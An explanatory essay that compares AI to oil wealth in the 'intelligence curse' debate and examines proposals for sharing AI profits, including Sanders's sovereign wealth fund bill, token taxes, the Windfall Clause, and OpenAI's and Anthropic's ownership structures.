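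The same change could free a dictator from having to rely on his supporters. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that even dictators need a coalition to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that its members can desert. On 31 January 2011, for example, the Egyptian army announced that it would not use force against protesters, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned eleven days later. An army of drones and robots that always followed orders could not have deserted him. In selectorate theory's terms, automation would shrink the winning coalition.

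### How much work AI replaces

Specialists disagree about the first premise, which is a forecast. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), many economists expect AI to destroy some jobs and create others, as the Industrial Revolution did, while many AI researchers expect AGI to replace human labour quickly, especially once it can control robots. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution plausible but says it has not happened yet. Companies take time to reorganise around a new technology, and productivity often dips before it rises.

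Drago and Laine themselves list similar obstacles, including regulation, trade unions and sceptical managers. Some senior jobs depend on prestige or personal relationships, and robots lag behind software.

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites some early evidence, from 2025, that young workers in jobs exposed to AI had lost ground by about 16 per cent, while experienced workers had not. It also warns that new jobs can arrive too late for the people who need them. In Britain, output per worker grew quickly between about 1790 and 1830 while real wages stagnated, which economic historians call Engels' pause.

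A pause like that would do great harm, but it would not produce the intelligence curse, which requires AI to replace nearly all workers. A government that still gets a third of its revenue from workers has a good reason to keep them healthy and educated.

### What happens to the taxes

Wages could stop supplying revenue without AI profits taking their place. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

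(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital owners' share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 1 and capital owners receive 40 per cent of income, the maximum is 37.5 per cent of GDP. If they receive 90 per cent, the maximum falls to about 9 per cent.

Whether the state recovers the tax lost when AI replaces a worker depends on who gets the profits and where. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) puts the tax on employing someone at about a third of the labour cost, so a company that spends $60,000 on a worker generates about $20,000 in tax. If the company replaces the worker with an AI service costing $10,000, it makes $50,000 more profit. A corporate tax of 21 per cent, the American federal rate, would raise $10,500 from that. If the AI service cost nearly as much as the worker, most of the money would go to the AI company. If that company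 kept its profits abroad, the worker's government might collect almost nothing.

Oil revenue usually reaches the treasury early because oilfields cannot move and governments control most of the world's oil, whereas AI revenue goes first to private companies. Irwin and colleagues note that multinationals can transfer ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. They also note that a few rich countries have most of the advanced chips and nearly all the leading developers.

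Most countries would therefore be buying AI, more like oil importers than exporters. A country that lost its wage taxes to a foreign AI company would have neither productive workers nor a windfall, and its government might cut schools and clinics because it lacked the money.

If a country does host a successful AI company, its treasury might come to depend on that company. The executives could then demand favours by threatening to move the company abroad, which would in effect make them part of the winning coalition. The intelligence curse is more plausible in such countries, but there are only a handful of them.

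### Spending on people the state does not need

The third premise has some historical support. Among Blanton and Fargher's premodern states, those that taxed their own people provided public services much more widely than those that relied on income from estates or trade monopolies. Colombian towns did more with property taxes than with oil royalties. Equatorial Guinea closely resembles the state that Drago and Laine fear.

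Some papers on AI make claims that the record doesn't support. Irwin and colleagues name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states with abundant oil and write that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty". This is wrong about Oman, which has a welfare state, and about Saudi Arabia, where citizens have free health care and schooling. There are poor migrants in the Gulf, but the claim is about citizens.

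Drago and Laine are more careful. They quote Eibl and Hertog on the contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea and accept that oil states sometimes build large safety nets. But they also use the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an example of the curse, because it has $24 trillion in untapped minerals and nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. Minerals still in the ground bring a government no revenue, and the country has suffered decades of war, so its poverty is weak evidence of how rulers spend a windfall.

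The premise that states invest in people for the sake of their output is hardest to defend in the Gulf states. Foreign workers do much of the productive work there, and the revenue depends very little on citizens' labour. Yet governments spent on citizens, who could threaten the regime, and largely excluded the migrants. If the premise were right, the migrants would have got the better schools and clinics.

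Democracies also spend heavily on people who produce little. Manhattan Institute's *The Overextended Retirement State* explains that one motive for American public pensions during the Great Depression was to move less productive older workers out of the workforce. Politicians and voters also have selfish reasons to support pensions, since pensioners vote and today's workers expect to retire. Congress has been less reliable in supporting children, who cannot vote. In 2021 it expanded a tax credit for families, which helped cut child poverty to 5.2 per cent by the government's broader measure, but it then let the expansion lapse. The rate rose to 12.4 per cent in 2022.

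These cases suggest that political power protects people better than productivity does. Drago and Laine say that votes and revolts matter too, so the cases don't quite refute them, but most of their argument then depends on how AI would affect political power. Education may be an exception, because Endrikat found that autocracies dependent on resources spent less on it and perhaps more on pensions and benefits. A government that didn't need its people as workers might therefore still pay their pensions but cut funding for universities.

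### Welfare won by the threat of revolt

Oman is evidence that an autocrat with oil money will build a welfare state if he fears a mass movement. Drago and Laine give three reasons not to rely on this.

A ruler who wants to stay in power and fears a revolt has an incentive to provide clinics, even if he would still prefer to keep the money. That preference is one reason given for saying that a revolt does not "break" the curse, but the clinics treat people regardless of it. Drago and Laine themselves say that the powerful care about others partly because others can remove them.

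They also argue that the concession is unstable, since a regime can go back to repression once the danger has passed. Evidence from the Gulf only partly supports this. Oman kept its services long after the rebels had gone, and Saudi Arabia compensated many households when it cut subsidies. However, both governments knew that a new movement could form, so these cases don't show that welfare would continue if revolt were no longer possible.

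Their third and strongest reason concerns that possibility. With advanced AI, a state could detect nearly every threat early, and cheap autonomous drones could make an armed uprising hopeless. In the earlier invented example, a ruler with $10 billion would spend $2 billion on services to cut his risk of overthrow to 5 per cent only if the risk started above 24 per cent. If surveillance reduced the starting risk to 10 per cent, he would not pay for the services, because he would keep an average of $9 billion without them and $7.6 billion with them.

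If AI also cut the cost of the same clinics and schools to $200 million, the ruler would keep an average of $9.3 billion by providing them. This would benefit him financially at any starting risk of revolt above about 7 per cent, so even a modest fear of revolt could be enough to persuade him. Below that level, he would keep them open only out of habit or goodwill.

No historical case can test how much AI would reduce the risk, because no ruler has had an army that could not refuse orders. Opponents might also use AI to organise in secret or attack the state's machines. But a government that controls the data centres and telephone networks starts with a large advantage.

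### Fewer supporters and cheaper services

Selectorate theory gives a rough idea of what happens when AI changes the size of the coalition and the cost of public services. In the earlier example, a leader needed 100 supporters from a selectorate of 10,000, a unit of the public good cost 1,000, and she spent 2.5 per cent of her budget on public goods. The table shows what happens when the number of supporters she needs (W), the cost of the public good (p) or both fall by a factor of ten. The last column shows the amount of services people receive relative to the starting point.

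| W | p | Share for public goods | Amount of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.25% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 22% | 89 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.5% | 10 |

Having fewer supporters to pay lowers the public's share of spending, while cheaper services raise it. When both the number of supporters (W) and the cost of services (p) fall tenfold, the share returns to about 2.5 per cent, because it depends on the ratio of W to p. Each unit of money now buys ten times as much, so people get about ten times the services. With ten supporters, the cost would only have to fall by roughly two-thirds, to about 315, for people to receive as much as they did at the start. A ruler could therefore depend much less on her supporters, spend a smaller share on the public and still provide better clinics.

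The example leaves out lost wages, which may matter more than anything in the table. Oil did not take away an Omani farmer's living, so even a small government clinic made him better off. If AI takes people's jobs, the state has to replace their incomes before they are any better off, and even ten times as many clinics would not cover their rent. The example also omits elections and revolt, and it assumes that only public services get cheaper. If private luxuries became cheaper at the same rate, the leader with ten supporters would still spend only 0.25 per cent on the public, which would buy about as many services as at the start. Land and energy might not get cheaper at all.

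It also assumes that automation would reduce the number of supporters a leader needs. In a democracy, the voting rules set that number, and a robot army changes it only if the leader is willing to ignore an election. A dictator would still need people to maintain the machines and hold the passwords. A general might lose his influence to an engineer who can switch off the drones, and a ruler who imports the drones would depend on a foreign supplier.

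Rulers have long hired outsiders so that they depend less on their own people. Obiang used Moroccan troops as his guard, and Qaboos relied on British officers and Iranian soldiers. Obiang neglected his people while Qaboos built a welfare state, so a loyal outside force did not determine how either man spent his oil money. But both still needed some local soldiers and officials, and the ruler of a fully automated state would not.

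### Everyone, or everyone except the owners

Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups might use AI to seize power, disputes the idea that people in general would lose control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, he accepts that people would no longer earn wages but argues that someone would still own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages heavily. He also argues that the heads of the leading states and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and would be few enough to agree on a response.

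Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few people and thinks a loss of power by all of humanity is much less likely. He excludes the case of AI systems that do not reliably do what people want, which he regards as a different problem.

This disagreement has less bearing on who benefits from AI profits than it seems to. Davidson agrees with Drago and Laine that states would have less incentive to serve citizens whose labour had no value. A person with no savings or job may not much care whether the profits go to a few hundred shareholders or to nobody.

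The disagreement matters more for the remedy. If human owners keep their wealth, a government can tax it and share it out. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal status like a company's for AI agents, takes this view. It argues that political disempowerment should be addressed through politics, since humans would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. It adds that taxing AI agents might do less economic damage than taxing people, because agents may not value leisure and so would not work less when taxed.

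But taxes and property rights both need a state to enforce them. Today someone who loses her savings can still earn a wage. If she lived entirely on dividends or benefits, one hostile law could leave her with nothing, so she would depend on the state's goodwill far more than a worker does. The vote would protect her only if voters could still constrain a government that doesn't need them for anything else, and that is the point in dispute.

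Another suggestion is to give everyone a personal AI that represents their political interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that millions of assistants serving different people would struggle to coordinate against states and corporations. It concludes that people need a state committed to empowering them. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* suggests citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, which could include people whom elections leave out, although an assembly has only as much power as a government is willing to give it.

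Davidson also thinks society can deal with the problem as it appears, because it would develop slowly and in plain sight. *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago's earlier essay that gave the series its name, suggested that the outcome might be settled within one to five years of the arrival of AI that can replace workers. Norway took 27 years from its first big oil discovery to its first deposit in the fund. A country on Drago's timetable would have to act much faster, or act before such AI arrives.

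### Are AI profits rents?

All of this assumes that AI will produce large profits to share. Those profits count as rents only if they exceed the normal return on the investment behind them, and at least one leading developer is not yet profitable. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 before a planned sale of shares. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), it had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and spent 55 per cent of that on computing and infrastructure.

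*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, about five times revenue. That figure makes the business look weaker than it is, because computing costs were $8.9 billion and cannot explain most of the loss. The net loss for the previous year, 2025, was also misleading. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that $34 billion of that year's $42 billion loss was an accounting charge. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the operating loss, a better guide to the business, at $8 billion.

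Anthropic also has to keep spending. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts its commitments at $441 billion, about 27 times its revenue for the half-year. A leaked draft a month earlier had included $518 billion of computing commitments, most of which the company could not cancel. Oil needs investment too, but a good field can pay its owner for decades, while an AI developer that stopped investing would soon be selling an outdated product. Today's losses don't rule out enormous rents later, and investors are presumably paying for the computers because they expect those rents.

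Whether AI companies make large profits depends on how much competition they face. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that competition will keep profits low. Training the world's best model is extremely expensive, but other developers can match it about six months later for a fraction of the cost, and many of them give their models away. User data no longer gives the leaders much protection, because developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have huge revenues and very thin margins. On a trillion dollars of revenue, a 2 per cent margin would leave a profit of $20 billion, while a monopolist that kept half would make $500 billion.

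Korinek and the researcher Jai Vipra argued the opposite in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). They wrote that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Their later work, summarised in *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, adds that a company with better AI can use it to develop the next model faster, so a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up. They accept that the market is also growing, which leaves room for more companies.

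The two sides partly disagree about how much a six-month lead matters. If a six-month-old model is good enough for most customers, free copies will hold prices down, but if AI does most of the research on its successors, the lead could be decisive. Goldstein and Salib are more convincing about the market so far, but their case depends on followers continuing to keep up.

Even a monopolist could not charge whatever it liked. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model an AI provider that charges both for access and for each use. The most it can charge per use depends on what displaced workers could earn elsewhere. If people would do a task for $30, no business will pay an AI company $40 for it, and if workers become desperate enough to accept $15, the company has to charge less too. Rents are also hard to regulate in this model, because the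 company responds to a limit on one fee by raising the other.

Competition among model developers can also move the rents elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib treat chips and cloud computing as separate markets, and the clearest rents so far have been in chips. Nvidia made about $73 billion in profit on $130 billion in revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Google now designs its own chips, which may reduce such margins. Drago and Laine cite the economist Matthew Barnett's argument that scarce inputs such as land could take a growing share of output as AI labour becomes abundant. In that case, the rents would go more to landlords and power companies than to AI developers.

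If AI profits were low, the comparison with oil would be less apt because a ruler would have little to seize. Low profits would not restore the wages people had lost to AI, though. Customers would gain from cheap AI, but people with no income would soon be unable to buy it.

### American and Chinese AI companies

The leading American AI developers operate in an established democracy, and oil windfalls have seldom turned established democracies into dictatorships. If the United States taxed large AI profits, the experience of Norway and Alaska suggests that most of the money would go to services, savings or cash for residents, after much debate and with some favours for well-organised groups.

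This comparison is imperfect because Norwegians and Alaskans kept working. Norway's government still needs its people to pay taxes and staff its hospitals and army. No democracy has yet received a windfall that let it do without most of its voters' taxes and work, so the record cannot show whether democratic control would then weaken, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. The record does count against the assumption that a rich state will abandon its people as soon as it has another source of money.

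China's leading developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, work under a government that voters cannot remove. On Eibl and Hertog's account, that government would share AI profits if it feared that millions of unemployed people might organise to replace it, but would have less reason to do so if it could detect such a movement early. Chinese companies have also released many of their models for free. This leaves fewer direct profits for the state to collect, though it can still gain by using the models in its offices, factories and police force.

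## Who would own AI profits under current proposals

In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill that would give the American public half of every large AI company in the country. President Donald Trump has talked about companies voluntarily handing over smaller stakes. Three Oxford researchers want governments to tax the use of AI models, and the founders of Anthropic have promised to give away most of their shares. What ordinary people would get depends on who collects the money, who decides how to spend it and who could later change the rules.

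### Half of every large AI company

Under the U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, each company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares. A company with a billion shares would issue another billion to the Treasury, halving every existing owner's percentage stake. If it later issued more shares, it would owe the Treasury an equal number. If it underpaid, the public's stake would rise to 60 per cent.

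The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robots or very large AI models. It would reach chip designers such as Nvidia, which have earned the clearest rents so far. But it would cover any business with "activities related to" these things, which might include a builder or a power company. Companies that also have non-AI businesses, such as Google and Amazon, would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. By comparison, AT&T had about two years to break up its telephone monopoly in the 1980s.

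Sanders argues that AI is a public resource because it learned from humanity's books, art, code and conversations. By that argument, a Kenyan novelist whose work helped train a model has as good a claim as an American one, but the fund would pay only people in the United States.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would choose four from lists written by the Senate majority leader and three from lists written by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, or work for one in the two years before their term or the five years after it.

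The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. That protection may be weak, since in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove similarly protected members of other independent agencies while their lawsuits continued.

The commission would vote the public's shares and appoint company directors. Its goals would include worker welfare, public safety and fair competition as well as financial solvency, and its directors could pursue them even when that reduced profits. It might therefore save jobs but reduce everyone's dividend. Norway's fund largely avoids this conflict by investing only abroad.

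### Could the fund pay $1,000 a person?

Sanders's office bases the fund's $7 trillion value on current share prices in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Paying out 5 per cent a year would provide $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people.

Sanders said these payments would come from company dividends, so the fund would not have to sell shares, but he acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Because private shareholders would own the other half, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the public to receive $350 billion. That is 5 per cent of the companies' combined value. Large American companies typically pay a little over 1 per cent. If the AI companies paid 1 per cent, each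 person would get about $200.

Even that may be optimistic for the AI developers. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). But by November it had committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). It is unlikely to pay large dividends soon.

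The bill also would not guarantee anyone a payment. It would let Congress spend 5 per cent of the fund each year, but legislators would have to approve the money and could put it into health care, schools or housing instead. Alaska's annual payment to residents shrank considerably when legislators had to vote on it.

Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

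### Objections to public ownership

Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would control the companies and have an incentive never to let them fail. The bill bans using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still rescue a company with other money, and would face more pressure to do so if voters' dividends depended on that company.

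The American Action Forum, a conservative policy institute, warns that government directors with the same goals would sit on the boards of competing companies. American law normally bans one person from serving on the boards of two competitors, because the companies might stop competing. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate companies, but the institute doubts anyone could enforce this. The risk seems real, because directors who all wanted to protect jobs could slow automation across the industry without discussing it.

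Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) says the bill would create a new system of regulation. (The headline is wrong about the payment, which would be $1,000 a year.) Sanders would not dispute the point about regulation, because he wants the public to be able to stop harmful AI developments. The companies would probably argue in court that the government was taking private property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids.

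Another objection is that a government in deficit has no surplus to invest. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, notes that economists on the left and right have warned that an American fund would add to the national debt. This objection is stronger against buying shares than against collecting them as a tax. But a government that borrows while holding shares it collected as a tax is still choosing to gamble on AI companies instead of selling the shares to repay debt.

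### Stakes that companies would give voluntarily

Trump told a reporter in June that government stakes in AI companies would make the public "very rich" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’*). He said he would meet technology executives about the idea, but later reports said they had not yet received invitations. People in the industry who support the idea have suggested stakes of 1 to 5 per cent, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), which calculates that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Divided equally, that would be a one-time payment of about $175 per American.

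In April 2026, OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the fund would invest in AI developers and in companies that use their software. By July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed that the leading developers each give the government 5 per cent of their shares. Tom's Hardware found no indication that Google, Meta or Anthropic would take part, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary.

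If the companies in Sanders's plan gave the public a 5 per cent stake instead of half, the same calculation would produce about $100 a person each year. The companies might face less regulation in return, because the government decides whether to restrict the release of powerful models and would lose money by restricting a company it partly owned. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies want this protection from regulation, as well as protection from Chinese competition. The public could therefore end up less protected from the companies in exchange for a small share of their profits.

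The shares could instead go to individuals through Trump accounts, investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. The investor Brad Gerstner, who campaigned for the accounts, favours voluntary contributions and expects companies to commit another $100 billion, according to Fox Business' *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts*. The 2025 law limits the accounts to funds that track broad indexes of American shares, so Congress would have to change it before they could hold OpenAI shares directly.

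A personal account gives its owner a stronger claim than a promised dividend, because a later government could take it back only by taxing or confiscating private property. But an adult who loses a job to AI cannot live on a child's account. Owners can also sell their assets. In 1992 the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a few investors built up large holdings.

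### A tax on tokens

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. AI companies charge many customers by the token. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the customer's country. A country with no AI companies or data centres of its own could therefore still collect revenue.

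The tax authority would need to know how many tokens a company had sold. Cloud companies, whose computers run the models, would compare the bills with their own records. If that failed, the authority would charge a standard amount based on average use of each model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model. Irwin and colleagues accept that the first two methods are unsolved problems. A company could secretly swap in a cheaper model or hide some of the tokens a model uses while working out its answer.

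A business that runs a free model on its own machines would avoid the tax, because nobody would bill it for using the model. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such users, which would be a large undertaking for a sales tax. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to when other countries taxed its internet companies. A group of countries acting together, such as the European Union, would be harder to intimidate.

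More seriously, the tax would miss much of the work that AI takes over. It would tax sales to final consumers but exempt services that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. An accounting firm that replaced its junior staff with AI and kept selling audits would pay nothing.

Even without that exemption, the tax would raise little. In the earlier example of a worker replaced by a $10,000 AI service, a 10 per cent token tax would recover $1,000 of the roughly $20,000 in lost tax, and recovering all of it would require a 200 per cent rate. Irwin and colleagues argue that token taxes would bring in steadier revenue than taxes on computation, because an answer of the same length uses the same number of tokens even if it takes less computing. But because their tax is a percentage of the bill rather than a fixed charge per token, revenue would still fall whenever competition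 lowered prices.

Under the proposal, the token tax would begin only after AI profits passed a high threshold. If competition kept profits low while AI replaced workers, governments could lose revenue from wage taxes without the token tax ever beginning.

### The Windfall Clause and OpenAI's profit cap

Some researchers hoped that AI companies would commit to sharing their profits before they had much to lose by it. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract in which a company would promise to share profits above a very high threshold, such as 1 per cent of world output. That threshold would now be about $1.2 trillion a year, far more profit than any company has ever made. A company that promised a fifth of its profits above the threshold and made $2 trillion in a year would owe $160 billion.

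Signing the Windfall Clause would have cost a company almost nothing in 2020, which was meant to make signing easy. But no leading developer is known to have signed, and a company with profits large enough to owe money under the contract might also be powerful enough to avoid paying.

OpenAI limited its investors' returns in 2019. Its first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Any profit beyond the investors' limits would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this system with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

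Suppose, for illustration, that the old cap had limited investors and staff to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI were worth $800 billion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the old rule, but its new 26 per cent stake would be worth $208 billion. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received $4 trillion under the old rule, compared with $1.3 trillion under the new one. These figures leave out the extra shares the non-profit could receive if the share price rose more than tenfold. The new arrangement is better for the non-profit unless AI profits become enormous, which is the case the cap was designed for. OpenAI was able to drop the cap before it ever applied, although the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change.

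### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 under an arrangement that separates wealth from control. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company made up of its seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters but no right to profits. The founders could give away 98 per cent of their ordinary shares and keep that vote, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

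The founders' share is enough to elect three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. The trust has five seats, one of them vacant when the company listed, and its members choose their own successors. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

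The law requires Anthropic to balance its shareholders' interests with a public benefit, the responsible development of AI. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may restrain the company, but it gives the public no claim on Anthropic's profits and no vote on the trustees.

Sanders's bill would disrupt this arrangement by giving the government half of every class of share, apparently including the classes held by the founders' company and the trust. The commission could then probably block either of them, though it could not outvote them.

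### When a few founders decide

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity in the company. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, their combined shares were worth about $150 billion and the pledges about $120 billion.

Anthropic has also set aside 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, for a Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company's board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. The fund might give to charities or directly pay particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs. But Anthropic owns the fund outright, and its recipients and governance were still undecided in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into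 Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

In selectorate theory's terms, all this is discretionary money, which could pay for monuments as easily as for clinics.

The best argument for leaving the money with donors is that they can help people to whom no government answers. If the founders gave away 5 per cent of the $120 billion each year, that would be $6 billion, or about $18 per American. GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose former managing director is one of Anthropic's trustees, estimates that the most effective health charities in poor countries save a life for roughly $5,000. At that rate, $6 billion would save about 1.2 million lives a year. The true number would be lower because the cheapest opportunities would run out, but the money would still do far more good than $18 for each American. An elected government would struggle to send that much of its AI revenue abroad. Donors can also fund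 work whose benefits are decades away.

The founders do not have to choose those charities, however, and the people they might help could not replace them if they chose badly. The political theorist Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large foundations exercise public power with very little accountability, though he defends those that run long-term experiments governments avoid. Taxpayers share the cost, because Americans who donate shares avoid capital gains tax on them and can usually deduct part of their value. Charities that depend on the founders of an AI company may also be reluctant to criticise it.

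Andrew Carnegie paid for more than 2,500 libraries in the decades around 1900, usually on the condition that the town provide a site and promise to support the library from its taxes every year. The libraries could then keep running without his involvement, and residents could hold their own council responsible for keeping them open. AI donors could do something similar by building clinics that a government has agreed to run, although this works only where the government can afford it.

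### Who could take the money back

| Proposal | Who collects | Who decides its use | Who can change the rule | Citizens' claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | A federal fund that owns half of each company | Congress decides payments and a commission votes the shares | Congress and the president, by ordinary law | No right to a fixed payment |
| Voluntary stakes | The government, a public fund or personal accounts | Not settled | The companies before a transfer, the government afterwards | Strong for shares in personal accounts, weak otherwise |
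| Token tax | The government of the customer's country | That government, through its budget | Its legislature | Only through elections |
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation, as a shareholder | Its board | Its board, under the eye of state attorneys general | None |
| Anthropic's fund | A company that Anthropic owns | Undecided in late October 2026 | Anthropic's board | None |
| Founders' pledges | Charities the founders choose | The founders | The founders | None |

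Some Americans already have an indirect stake. The Information's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* reports that several large public pension plans stand to gain from Anthropic's rise. Their members have a legal right to a pension, but the amount usually depends on salary and years of service, so much of the gain may go to taxpayers, who would otherwise pay more into the plans.

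Sanders's bill would create its fund through ordinary law, so a future Congress could abolish it just as easily. The voluntary plans would rely on agreements that their parties could renegotiate. A constitutional amendment like the one that protects the principal of Alaska's fund would be much harder to undo, but a federal amendment would normally need the approval of two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states.
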